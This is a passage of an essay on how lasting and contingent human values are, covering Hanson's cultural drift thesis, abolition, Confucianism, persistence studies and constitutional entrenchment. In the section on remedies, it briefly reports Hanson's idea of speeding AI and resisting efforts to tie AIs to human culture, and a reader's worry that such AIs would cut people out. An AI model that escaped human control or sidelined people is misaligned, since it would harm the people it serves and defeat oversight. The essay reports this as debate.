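| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, merging into one elite monoculture |
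| Selection | Famine, war and disease removed cultures that went wrong | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility take centuries to matter |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Change within cultures | People tried to keep the old ways | Activists and youth movements try to change them |

An invented example shows why the number of cultures matters. Suppose each culture has a 90% chance of drifting into serious trouble within some period, independently of the others. The chance that every culture does so is 90% in a world with one culture, 35% with ten, and about 0.003% with a hundred. Cultures that avoid serious trouble can then replace those that don't. Much of this protection disappears if the cultures copy each other.

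In *Old Folks See Culture Change* (April 2024), Hanson suggests that most possible cultures would be harsh and dysfunctional, so a culture that drifts without correction will probably get worse. Some of this drift may be random, but in *Our Big Oops* (February 2025) he adds that some may be predictable, because people are returning to habits that selection once suppressed. He thinks rich societies are becoming more like forager societies, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion, self-control and childbearing.

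#### The evidence from fertility

Hanson's main evidence for cultural drift is that people are having fewer children in a time of wealth, health and peace. He came to the subject by asking why, and found roughly half a dozen cultural trends that all contributed to this decline, including later parenthood and the expectation that parents give each child a lot of attention. In *Our Big Oops* he finds it plausible that rising mental illness, drug addiction, over-regulation and excessive spending on education and medicine are also signs of drift.

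He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups with many children would eventually take over, much as he thinks Christians took over the Roman Empire by doubling every twenty years for three centuries. The Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled at that rate for over a century. If they continued, they would number about 410 million in 200 years and 8 billion in just under 290. They might then grow rich, merge into a new monoculture and start drifting themselves.

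That forecast requires more than fourteen doublings in a row. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggests that the Amish might rediscover liberal values as they grow, and that the liberal ones could split off to form a new majority. Hanson's interviewer made a similar point about Israel, where very religious families keep supplying members to less religious communities. Hanson answers that people leave strict groups partly because a large, attractive civilisation is there to take them in, and that those who leave won't automatically rebuild it once it has shrunk.

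The link between population and innovation is also uncertain. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the interviewer calls this link the weakest part of Hanson's case. He notes that Charles Jones, whose economic model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, a founder of the study of cultural evolution, thinks universities and laboratories have made invention less dependent on the number of people. Hanson thinks Boyd is mistaken, probably because Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. The interviewer adds that AI and growing computing power could more than make up for a smaller population.

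Low fertility is good evidence that some shared norms no longer produce enough children to replace the people who hold them, but not that norms in general have gone wrong, because contraception or the cost of housing could explain much of the fall. Low fertility is also consistent with strong selection among ideas. People now learn most of their ideas from friends, schools and the media, so an idea that lowers birth rates can still spread very fast.

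Hanson replies that fertility is only a symptom, and that culture would go wrong in other ways even if governments fixed the birth rate. To support that, he would need independent signs specified in advance. Researchers have also done little to establish how strong selection and chance are in general. According to *A Computational Model for Measuring Adaptability Among U.S. Farmers*, biologists have long argued about their relative importance, but students of culture have hardly debated it.

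#### The proposed remedies

In *culture status report*, from December 2024, Hanson gave himself a 15% chance of being wrong about culture and put the chance of extinction at 6%. His estimates of the chances of three ways out were all much higher than the median answers in his polls.

| Way out | Hanson's estimate | Poll median implied by his comparison | What people could do to help |
|---|---|---|---|
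| Insular, fertile groups replace the present civilisation | 25% | About 0.8% | Join or found such a group, and get it to save things worth keeping |
| Human-level AIs multiply and develop their own cultures | 17% | About 5% | Speed up AI, and resist efforts to stop it from evolving separately |
| Governments successfully push culture to be more adaptive | 14% | About 0.07% | Persuade citizens to adopt long-term goals that a collapse would ruin |

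He favours the last solution. He would have citizens adopt a goal they could treat as sacred, such as getting a million people living in space as soon as possible, and entrust it to a government that could achieve it. He proposes futarchy, a system he designed, in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to meet them. The government would have to prevent a collapse to reach the goal, so nobody would have to care about cultural drift as such.

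In a later post, *the end of culture*, he describes his best remedies as variations on one plan, which is to replace accidental cultural change with deliberate steering. People would have to learn to manage culture, build more competent governments and value adaptation more. He thinks the last is the hardest.

He also suggests letting markets run more of life, since firms that adapt badly go bankrupt. One option he lists, without favouring it, is that for-profit orphanages could raise children and sell them at eighteen. He accepts that most people hate this idea. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is more hopeful about letting markets shape the cultures of AIs, provided people neither love AIs enough to shield them from competition nor fear them enough to tie them to human culture. A reader asks why anyone would want this, since the obvious adaptation for such AIs would be to cut people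 out altogether.

A reader of *culture status report* doubts that selection is the only way to correct a culture's mistakes. Scientists can now improve crops and develop vaccines without waiting for whole societies to starve or die of plague, and people who notice that birth rates are too low could act on that too. Hanson points to China, whose government knows that fertility is low and has far more power than most to change how people live, but in his view isn't doing nearly enough to raise it.

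### Whether adaptive values are worth having

A woman who wants hens out of cages, whether or not that helps her culture grow, might wonder why maladaptive cultural drift should bother her. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away". Anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist and to keep enough of the culture to carry on the work.

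This gives her a reason to want her culture to survive, but not to want whichever values survive best. A more adaptive culture might keep hens in cages because cheap eggs help it feed more children. Someone who thinks everybody's welfare counts equally has a similar problem if cultures that favour their own members tend to outcompete others. In the interview, Hanson suggests that people choose the few things they care about most and combine them with whatever is adaptive. That is sensible advice if the combination can last, but it makes adaptiveness something people accept for the sake of their other values rather than something they value for itself.

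"Adaptive" is also ambiguous. A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complains that Hanson uses the word for a culture that spreads, for a culture that helps its members have children, and now for an AI that makes money for its owner. Something can be adaptive in one of these senses but not another. The reader argues, for example, that capitalism lowers birth rates by encouraging people to put work and possessions ahead of family.

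*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that when people look at their culture from the outside, as Hanson asks, an infertile liberal culture losing out to the Amish looks like selection working properly. All the losses he fears, such as less innovation and less liberty, are losses only by the standards of the dying culture.

In reply, Hanson accepts that people should want to save their culture because they value things in it. He means the outside view to show them that it is in danger. He adds that the fall of such a global culture would probably do great damage everywhere. This is a fair answer, because people can use an outside view to predict what will happen and still judge it by their own values. It is also consistent with his willingness to accept descendants whose values differ from ours, since he is trying to save only a few things, above all open inquiry.

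He still needs a way to tell which recent changes were mistakes. He grew up in the culture he criticises, and he remarks in *Old Folks See Culture Change* that neither the values he learned when young nor the ones that replaced them came with detailed justifications. On The Jim Rutt Show, he says he has little confidence either way about any single change, but guesses that a thousand unchecked changes add up to something bad. That is a reason to worry about whether a culture still works, but not to think the old norms were morally better, since many of the cultures that selection sustained in 1700 practised slavery or serfdom.

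### Values that technology selects

Hanson's theory depends on selection having become weak. Another view is that technology and economic conditions select values strongly, and always have. The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way people get their energy largely determines which values succeed. Foragers mostly did well with equality and farmers with hierarchy, while industrial societies have done better with a return to equality and much less violence. On this view, people took up farming before they came to admire kings, and the farming societies that accepted kings then prospered.

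If this is right, values depend less on chance than the urn suggests. Many separate societies that took up farming would have ended up with similar values, whatever their first few draws had been. But technology doesn't seem to determine everything. Vegetarianism has long been much more common in India than in southern China, where the climate and crops are fairly similar, and Europe and the Middle East kept different religions for over a thousand years. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, also find that adapting to a common environment makes cultures more alike, but that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations remain more culturally diverse.

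Strong selection would make the future of the woman's values easier to predict, but not more to her liking. If concern for hens grew because people became rich enough to pay more for eggs, it would probably have grown in most versions of history, and it might fade in any version where people became poor again. Hanson thinks liberal values spread partly because the most successful societies were liberal and others feared being left behind. He expects those values to decline once innovation stops and societies no longer gain from being liberal, and people's approval of them today would do little to prevent that.

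## Historical evidence on how contingent and how lasting values are

If economic conditions select values as strongly as Morris thinks, industrial societies would have given up slavery in almost any version of history. MacAskill gives chance a larger role, and argues in *What We Owe the Future* that there was a real possibility of slavery remaining legal in a world with aeroplanes and computers. Abolition is a difficult example for his view, because few moral beliefs seem more secure today than the belief that slavery is wrong.

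### The case that abolition needed luck

Slavery was normal for most of recorded history, and its critics mostly objected to particular forms of it. In the mid-sixteenth century, for instance, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian MacAskill relies on most, told 80,000 Hours that before the eighteenth century no movement set out to abolish slavery itself. In 1787, a small group in London founded a society to end the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire.

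Many Britons thought slavery was wrong long before they did anything about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown compares them to people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway. He thinks the American Revolution led them to act. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which turned a shared embarrassment into a political issue. After the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show personal or national virtue.

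MacAskill gives further reasons to think that abolition depended partly on luck. If the United States had stayed in the empire, the planters would have had a bigger lobby within it. In France, people came to associate abolition with revolutionary violence, and Napoleon repealed the French abolition of 1794 after eight years. Even in 1824, Thomas Fowell Buxton, a leading British campaigner, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery had ended within seventy years. The historian Michael Taylor suggests that a short delay could have stalled the campaign altogether, because two other important campaigners died between 1833 and 1838.

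Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the abolitionists' success, because campaigners can choose to be brave and persistent but can't cause an empire to split.

Brown has also been more confident at some times than at others that abolition was contingent. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given how things stood in the eighteenth. In the Asterisk interview, he says he isn't claiming that abolition was unlikely or highly contingent, only that it wasn't a natural part of becoming modern. He thinks the most unlikely step was the start of the movement. He expects that once slavery was a permanent political issue, Britain and the United States would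 have faced some kind of crisis over it by the late nineteenth century. MacAskill takes seriously the bolder claim that without this particular campaign, slavery might still be widespread and legal today.

### Profits, revolts and moral trends

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation, arguing that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies were in decline and free-market ideas were on the rise. According to Wyman-McCarthy, research in the 1970s disproved the claim of economic decline, but the claim about ideas has held up better. Just before abolition, British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. The government had to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, to get the law passed.

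Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. He also doubts that machines would have ended it, because owners have used enslaved people for more than field work, including as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex.

*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) offers an economic explanation that doesn't require slavery to have become unprofitable. In its model, a group joins a campaign if its values favour the cause, it earns little from slavery, joining is easy, and its support makes success noticeably more likely. As more people join, joining gets easier for others. The Quakers, a Protestant group with strong objections to slavery, join first. Industry then makes manufacturers rich enough to affect the campaign's chances, and they bring in much of the middle class.

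Researchers matched about 12,000 antislavery petitions to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales and found that parishes sent more petitions as they industrialised. Manufacturers were the largest group to sign a surviving petition from Manchester, and they tended to sign earlier than people in other occupations. In Parliament, only one manufacturer had links to Caribbean plantations, compared with 30% of the merchants. But income from slavery doesn't fully explain views on abolition, since only 7% of MPs with noble titles had such links and they still tended to support abolition less than most MPs. Manufacturers also talked more about harm and fairness, even in speeches on other subjects.

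This makes abolition look less accidental, because other industrial countries might have produced a similar class with similar interests. But it doesn't refute Brown, because the Quakers still moved first, and he thinks the start of the movement was the part least likely to happen.

Enslaved people did a great deal to end slavery themselves. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, finds that MPs were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had revolts. Leon-Ablan argues that revolts lowered the value of slaves, which made owners more willing to accept compensation. Some enslaved people also used the law. The article *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct* describes a long dispute, which the 1833 Act settled, over whether enslaved people were private property or royal subjects with a right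 to legal protection.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill credits moral campaigners for abolition and neglects revolution, war and the buying off of slave owners. MacAskill's book doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. MacAskill's defence, which he takes from Brown, is that enslaved people's resistance needs no special explanation, but opposition to slavery from people who benefited from it does.

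That is a fair reason to study the campaigners, but a poor one for leaving revolts out of an estimate of contingency. If enslaved people would have kept rebelling in every version of history, their revolts would always have made slavery more expensive. But they had rebelled for thousands of years, and no revolt before Haiti's had ended slavery for good. Leon-Ablan's mechanism also needs a government willing to pay owners, and a campaign in Britain had put that on the agenda.

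Brown rejects the broader explanation that people become more humane as they get richer and better educated. The wealthiest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and Rome was both rich and probably the largest slaveholding society the world had seen. He also suspects that the abolitionists helped create the moral trend that is supposed to explain their success. The movement for women's rights grew partly out of the campaign against slavery, and disgust at the whipping of slaves helped turn people against whipping in the Royal Navy.

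### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that historians can look for.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What historians have found |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery stopped paying | Owners give it up without pressure | Brown knows of no case in the Americas |
| Industry empowered people with no stake in slavery | Manufacturers lead the opposition | They did so in Britain; other countries acted under British influence |
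| Revolts made slavery too costly | Owners and their MPs shift after revolts | British MPs did, but most earlier revolts changed little |
| Moral ideas were moving that way | Separate movements arise in several countries | France had early critics of slavery, but its organised campaign drew on Britain's |
| An unusual movement got lucky | Similar societies without the movement keep slavery | Hardly any society escaped British influence for long enough to tell |

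The predictions about other countries would be the most informative but are the hardest to check. MacAskill says he would count independent movements as strong evidence that liberal ideas made abolition very likely. But the founder of the French abolitionist society got the idea on a visit to London, and after 1815 Britain used treaties, bribes and its navy to make other governments give up the slave trade. The dozens of countries that abolished slavery therefore can't each be counted as independent evidence.

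Brown says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. Haiti is an exception, because its people freed themselves in the 1790s, when Britain was still the leading slave-trading power. Schliesser adds that some early Stoics arguably opposed slavery and that many cultures did not practice it. These cases weaken the claim that opposition to slavery was uniquely British, although none of them grew into a worldwide campaign.

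Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggests another test. If a general moral trend ended slavery, people should also have changed their minds about similar practices. The record is mixed. Women's rights advanced, but the United States conscripted almost two million men for the Vietnam War, and its constitution still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. Wiblin also finds it an awkward coincidence that abolition and the Industrial Revolution began in the same country at about the same time. Brown accepts that historians haven't settled how the two are connected.

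Even perfect records of what happened wouldn't show how likely it was. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each generation of 25 years has a 10% chance of starting a lasting movement against slavery, and that any such movement wins in the end. The chance that one starts is 34% within a century and 88% within 500 years. Abolition would then have been unlikely in the nineteenth century but very likely eventually. If the chance per generation is 1%, the figures fall to 4% and 18%.

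A single abolition movement, which began in 1787, is consistent with either set of figures. The thousands of years without such a movement suggest the lower chance, unless conditions in the eighteenth century raised it. Historians disagree about whether they did. MacAskill allows that slavery might have ended without this movement after some centuries or millennia. The delay would have been a catastrophe for the people enslaved in the meantime, and it could have become permanent if some event had locked in the values of a slaveholding world before an abolition movement arose.

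### Reversals after abolition

Slavery is now illegal everywhere, and Brown calls this indisputable progress, but the path there was uneven. Slavery had died out in England and France by the end of the twelfth century, and serfdom later gave way to free labour across western Europe. Europeans then enslaved Africans on an enormous scale. In parts of eastern Europe, serfdom became harsher after the Black Death. In China, slavery declined and revived with changes of dynasty until the government abolished it in 1909.

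The British ban of 1807 didn't end the Atlantic slave trade either. Richards (2025) reports in *Bonds of freedom* that traffickers took about three million people across the Atlantic after the ban, almost a quarter of the trade's total. Many of the Africans whom patrols freed from slave ships ended up in new forms of bondage.

The most serious reversals of abolition came in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, three quarters of them civilians. At the peak, they made up about a quarter of its workforce. In the Soviet Union, forced labour peaked in 1946 at about six million people, or 8% of the working population. Both were modern industrial states whose people had grown up long after most of the world had turned against slavery.

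MacAskill treats these cases as evidence that moral progress is easy to reverse. They are strong evidence that forced labour can easily return, but weaker evidence that people easily give up the belief that slavery is wrong. Soviet leaders ran labour camps while claiming to liberate workers, much as European governments justified colonial rule in Africa as a way to stamp out slavery. People can keep professing a norm long after it has stopped protecting anyone. It is also worrying that Nazi forced labour ended because Germany lost a war it might have won.

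The woman who wants hens out of cages should check how hens are kept, as well as whether the ban is still law. A country could keep its ban but import eggs from caged hens, or keep using cages under another name.

### China's Hundred Schools

MacAskill uses China to argue that values are often easy to shape at first and hard to change later. In the last centuries before China became a single empire in the third century BCE, many schools competed for followers and for influence over rulers, in what historians call the Hundred Schools of Thought period. Confucians taught duty, ritual and respect within the family, Mohists wanted people to care impartially for everyone, and Legalists relied on strict laws and harsh punishments. MacAskill compares this period to molten glass, and he thinks the glass had set by the Song dynasty, which began in 960 CE. Chinese ideology could still change by then,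 but with much more difficulty.

It wasn't obvious at the start that Confucianism would win. The Qin dynasty, which unified China in 221 BCE, followed Legalist ideas and suppressed rival schools, but it collapsed within about fifteen years. Emperors of the Han dynasty later gave Confucian learning official support, and for many centuries ambitious men had to master it to pass the examinations for government posts. MacAskill believes that the world is now going through a period like the Hundred Schools, and that advanced technology could end it.

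In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser objects that MacAskill never offers a way to measure how malleable a society is. Without one, it is easy to call a period malleable because a lasting order followed it. MacAskill also describes today's culture as increasingly uniform, which seems unlike the Hundred Schools period. One reader argues that values were far more diverse before European colonisation, when the Aztecs, for example, practised human sacrifice.

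Schliesser also points out that the age of the Hundred Schools was the Warring States period. Rival states gave rival thinkers somewhere to go, and he thinks the absence of an empire helped variety to flourish. On this reading, Chinese thought became less varied because rulers conquered their neighbours and then backed one school, not merely because time passed. By Schliesser's count, conquest is behind most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting values. If he is right, preventing empires and protecting the institutions that keep cultures different matter more for keeping values open than the age of a culture does.

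Continued government support seems to explain Confucianism's persistence better than early plasticity alone. In the urn model of increasing returns, an early lead tends to last. But Legalism had a huge early lead and an emperor's backing, and lost that lead within a generation. Confucianism lasted because government after government rewarded people for learning it. The government abolished the Confucian civil service examinations in 1905, and within a few decades Chinese revolutionaries were openly attacking Confucian values.

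A tradition can keep its name and its revered books for two thousand years while people change what they take from them. Song Confucians borrowed heavily from Buddhism, and one of them, Zhu Xi, wrote the commentaries that later examination candidates had to master. The Confucianism those candidates memorised might have been unfamiliar to Confucius.

Asterisk's review of *What We Owe The Future* treats abolition and Confucianism as proof that people can influence values for centuries. But the two cases don't show that anyone can tell in advance which efforts will last, since some schools lost out even though their founders were just as determined as the winners'.

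### Hatred that lasted six centuries

Economists have looked for lasting values by comparing many places. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and many towns, though not all, murdered their Jewish inhabitants. *Persecution Perpetuated*, by Voigtländer and Voth, examines whether the towns that committed these murders were also more hostile to Jews almost 600 years later.

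Their main sample has 325 towns with Jewish communities in both periods, of which 72% had a pogrom during the plague. They estimated an equation of this form:

modern antisemitism = *α* + *β* × *P* + *γ* × *X* + *ε*

*P* is 1 if the town had a medieval plague pogrom and 0 if it didn't. *X* stands for the town's population and its shares of Jews and Protestants, and *ε* for everything else. If *β* is above zero, towns with a pogrom were more antisemitic than otherwise similar towns without one.

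They found that towns with a plague pogrom were six times as likely to have attacks on Jews in the 1920s, and that the Nazi Party's 1928 vote share was 1.5 times as high there. These towns also deported a larger share of their Jews and sent more letters to an antisemitic newspaper.

The figure for attacks is uncertain because it depends on very few cases. Voigtländer and Voth report that 19 of the 20 pogroms of the 1920s took place in towns with a record of medieval violence. Only one happened elsewhere, and one more there would have roughly halved the ratio between the two groups of towns. The correlations between plague pogroms and the six modern measures range from about 0.11 to 0.23, so the medieval record accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in any of them. The link may be real, but a town's medieval history is a poor predictor of its modern behaviour.

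Persistence was weaker in northern ports of the Hanseatic League (a medieval trading network), in southern cities open to trade, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Most towns in the sample were small, and few outsiders moved in. These patterns fit the idea that families and neighbours pass values on, and that newcomers and trade interrupt the process.

### Ploughs and the work of women

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tests an older idea about how farming shaped gender roles. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working the soil with a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after children, so where people used ploughs, men did more of the fieldwork and women worked more at home. The paper examines whether beliefs about women's proper place lasted after people stopped farming.

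"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) combines records of how more than a thousand ethnic groups traditionally farmed with data on the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population descends from plough users. Across more than 160 countries, women's participation in the labour force in 2000 was roughly 15 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had. People with plough-using ancestors were also more likely to say that men should have priority when jobs are scarce.

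Societies with unequal gender roles might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so the study also compared places by whether their land suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat, or crops that don't, such as millet. The pattern also held among the children of immigrants, who live under the same laws but have different ancestors. This suggests that it persists partly because families pass on beliefs, and not only because old institutions survive.

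### When neighbours are not separate evidence

Morgan Kelly, an economic historian, argues in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many results of this kind may be accidents of geography. Nearby places resemble each other in climate, religion, wealth and much else. Two unrelated features that both vary smoothly across a map will often correlate by chance, and the relationship will then look highly significant under the usual formulas.

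Suppose, as a simplified example, that 325 towns fall into 13 regions and all 25 towns in a region are identical. A researcher who treats the towns as 325 separate observations has only 13, so the true margin of error is five times (√25) the reported one. The evidence for a correlation of 0.2 would look very strong with 325 observations, at about 3.7 times the standard error, but the correlation would be indistinguishable from chance with 13.

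Kelly re-examined more than two dozen published studies by replacing real historical variables with computer-generated noise that varied smoothly across the map. The noise often explained modern outcomes at least as well as the real variables did. The original explanations may still be true, but the reported significance is much weaker evidence for them than it seemed.

One reply is to compare nearby places. Voigtländer and Voth matched towns a few miles apart, only some of which had plague pogroms, so broad regional differences can't easily explain their results. Comparing immigrants' children helps in a similar way, although their parents' home countries are also neighbours with much in common.

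Statisticians have since worked on better tests. Müller and Watson, in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024), show that strong similarity between neighbouring places can produce false findings even after standard corrections, and propose ways to detect such similarity. Conley and Kelly (2025) recommend allowing for smooth geographic trends, grouping places into a few large clusters and checking every result against simulated noise. A persistence study that passes these checks deserves more trust than one that reports only a small margin of error.

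### What it means for a value to survive

Even a sound persistence study measures differences between places, which can last while values everywhere change. Suppose 90% of people in one region and 70% in another oppose caging hens, and three centuries later the figures are 30% and 10%. The gap is still 20 points, so an economist would find strong persistence, but the woman would find that most people in both regions no longer opposed caging hens. Likewise, the plough study could be right even if women have gained a great deal of freedom in every country.

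Historical case studies are better than regressions at showing what sustained a value, such as the examinations that rewarded Confucian learning, or what ended it. But historians tend to choose cases where something striking lasted or changed, so the cases are poor evidence of how often values survive. Regressions include places where little happened and can show how strong a link is on average, but they usually leave the reasons for it uncertain.

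The German study also illustrates that a value can last without being good, or even useful to the people who hold it. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that church carvings, plays and festivals helped antisemitism survive in some places where hardly any Jews had lived for centuries. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968.

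## Constitutions, endowments and other attempts to bind successors

Antisemitism survived in German towns for six centuries without anyone planning it. Some people, though, have deliberately tried to make their values last, by writing them into constitutions that are hard to amend or by leaving money to a fixed purpose forever. Their record is probably the best guide to what the woman who cares about hens could achieve by entrenching her cage ban.

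### Jefferson and Madison

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it "self evident" that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but not exhaust it. He argued that if a man could leave his debts attached to his land, he could spend several generations' income from it in his lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

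Jefferson calculated how long a generation's decisions could last. Using a French table of deaths, he imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year. It would always contain 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would therefore be gone after about 19 years, so he concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should expire by then. On the same principle, the living could repurpose land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges.

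He anticipated the reply that later people can repeal what they dislike. In practice, he wrote, representation is unequal, factions and bribery corrupt assemblies, and every proposal meets obstacles, so a bad law can outlive its support. If a law expires, its supporters have to pass it again, and opponents can usually block a law more easily than they can repeal one.

Madison sent his reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790. He feared that a government remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might have no government when the old one lapsed. If property laws expired too, people would fight over who owned what. He also argued that the living inherit improvements as well as land, and owe something to the dead who made them. A debt taken on to repel an invasion benefits people who aren't born yet, so it seems fair for them to help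 pay it.

Madison's best argument is about consent. He wrote that a majority has no natural right to bind a minority, so majority rule must rest on an earlier agreement that, in strict theory, everyone accepted. People who come of age later never accepted it. Unless they must all expressly consent, their silence has to count as consent, and if silence is enough for majority rule, it may be enough for old laws too. Jefferson's plan has the same problem, because someone who turned 21 the day after a vote would be bound by it for 19 years. But silence is weak evidence of consent when repeal is nearly impossible. If the woman's great-grandchildren keep her ban, they may approve of it, or they may just lack the two-thirds majority needed to repeal it.

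New Hampshire tried something milder than Jefferson's plan. Its 1784 constitution required a convention every seven years to consider changes, as Friedman (2014) describes in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*. The 1791 convention made substantial changes, and voters then rejected new conventions for many decades. The constitution is still in force. Regular review didn't bring the turmoil Madison feared, but New Hampshire's constitution, unlike those under Jefferson's plan, would not lapse if nobody acted.

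### Whether a society can tie itself to the mast

Entrenchment would be easier to justify if a society were binding itself for its own good. In 1979 the political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment, which means acting now to stop oneself from making a bad choice later. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would lure him to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Elster suggested that some democratic institutions, such as independent central banks, work similarly.

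Elster later came to doubt his earlier view. In *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he credits a criticism from his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than what he had argued before. He points out that Ulysses constrained others too, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

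Elster's *Ulises revisitado* gives several reasons to doubt that a society adopting a constitution is like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Many constitutional limits bind someone other than the people who wrote them. After Louis XVI massed troops around the French assembly, the assembly wrote into the constitution of 1791 that he could not bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. A majority can also bind its successors for its own advantage. If 51% of an assembly want strong property rights but expect to be outnumbered soon, they can vote to require a 67% majority for any change. Ulysses also had a rope and a crew to hold him, but a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its promises except a few international bodies and perhaps, some writers think, future AI.

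Elster still finds a few real cases of self-binding. In 1989–90, Hungary's constituent assembly set up a court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

The comparison also works only if the earlier decision is the sane one. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The question is serious for constitutions because the people who write them are rarely calm. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) finds that new constitutions nearly always follow a crisis, such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the collapse of a regime. Sweden's 1974 constitution is one of his few exceptions.

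The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that later majorities usually aren't overcome by panic or temptation. In his view, as described in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009), people in a free society disagree in good faith, and a change in the majority is only a change in how many people hold each view. If panic were the worry, a rule delaying decisions would be enough. In the woman's case, a parliament that votes for cages in a food shortage may be like Ulysses hearing the Sirens, but one that votes for them after years of research and debate is not.

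### How long constitutions last

Attempts to bind successors often fail. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 written constitutions in independent states from 1789 to 2006. By the end of that period, governments had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force.

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that national constitutions last 17 years on average. About 7% are replaced within two years, half are gone by 18 years, and 19% last 50. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, only about 15% would last 50 years, so the risk seems to fall slightly as constitutions get older. In their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the same researchers report that only half last more than 19 years, the period after which Jefferson argued a constitution should expire.

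The 2007 study puts the average lifespan of a constitution at about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. The legal scholar Jones found an average of 43 years across 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. Those still in force have lasted 105 years on average, so the famous ones are a misleading guide to how long a new constitution is likely to last.

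To explain the differences, Elkins and colleagues imagine a leader who wants more than the constitution allows. The leader can obey it, amend or reinterpret it, or get rid of it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. Decades later, presidents of Brazil and Argentina had their constitutions amended so they could run again, and those constitutions survived.

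Defeat in war, coups and new constitutions in neighbouring countries all raise the risk of replacement, although more than half of constitutions survive even major shocks. Approval by the public, through a referendum or an elected convention, lowers the risk in democracies but not in dictatorships. Courts with the power to review laws also help. But the ease of amendment has one of the largest effects:

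| How easy the constitution is to amend | Chance of lasting 50 years | Equivalent yearly risk of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (one standard deviation above average) | 70% | 0.7% |
| Hard (one standard deviation below average) | 13% | 4.0% |

These figures probably overstate how much a drafter can achieve by choosing the right amendment rule. Stable countries may choose different rules from unstable ones, and the study couldn't fully allow for this. The researchers also had to use formal procedures to estimate how easy each constitution was to amend. Ginsburg and Melton later compared 790 constitutions and found that those procedures didn't reliably predict how often countries amended them, perhaps because political habits matter more.

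Even if the effect is as large as it looks, it offers little reassurance to someone who wants a particular value to last. An amended constitution counts as having survived, whatever the amendments removed. The Brazilian and Argentine constitutions outlasted their limits on re-election. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* warns that people will replace a constitution that is too rigid to adjust. Norway's constitution, in force since 1814, originally barred Jews from the country. Parliament removed that ban in 1851, and few people now would say that doing so left the constitution less well preserved.

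A country that replaces its constitution can still keep much of the old one's content. Across 92 features, new constitutions correlated with the ones they replaced at 0.53, compared with 0.98 between versions of the same constitution before and after a year of amendments.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some drafters have tried to put particular principles beyond the reach of any majority. Delaware's constitution of 1776 made its declaration of rights, its two-chamber legislature and the state's name unamendable. In 1792 a new constitution changed the name from "The Delaware State" to "the State of Delaware".

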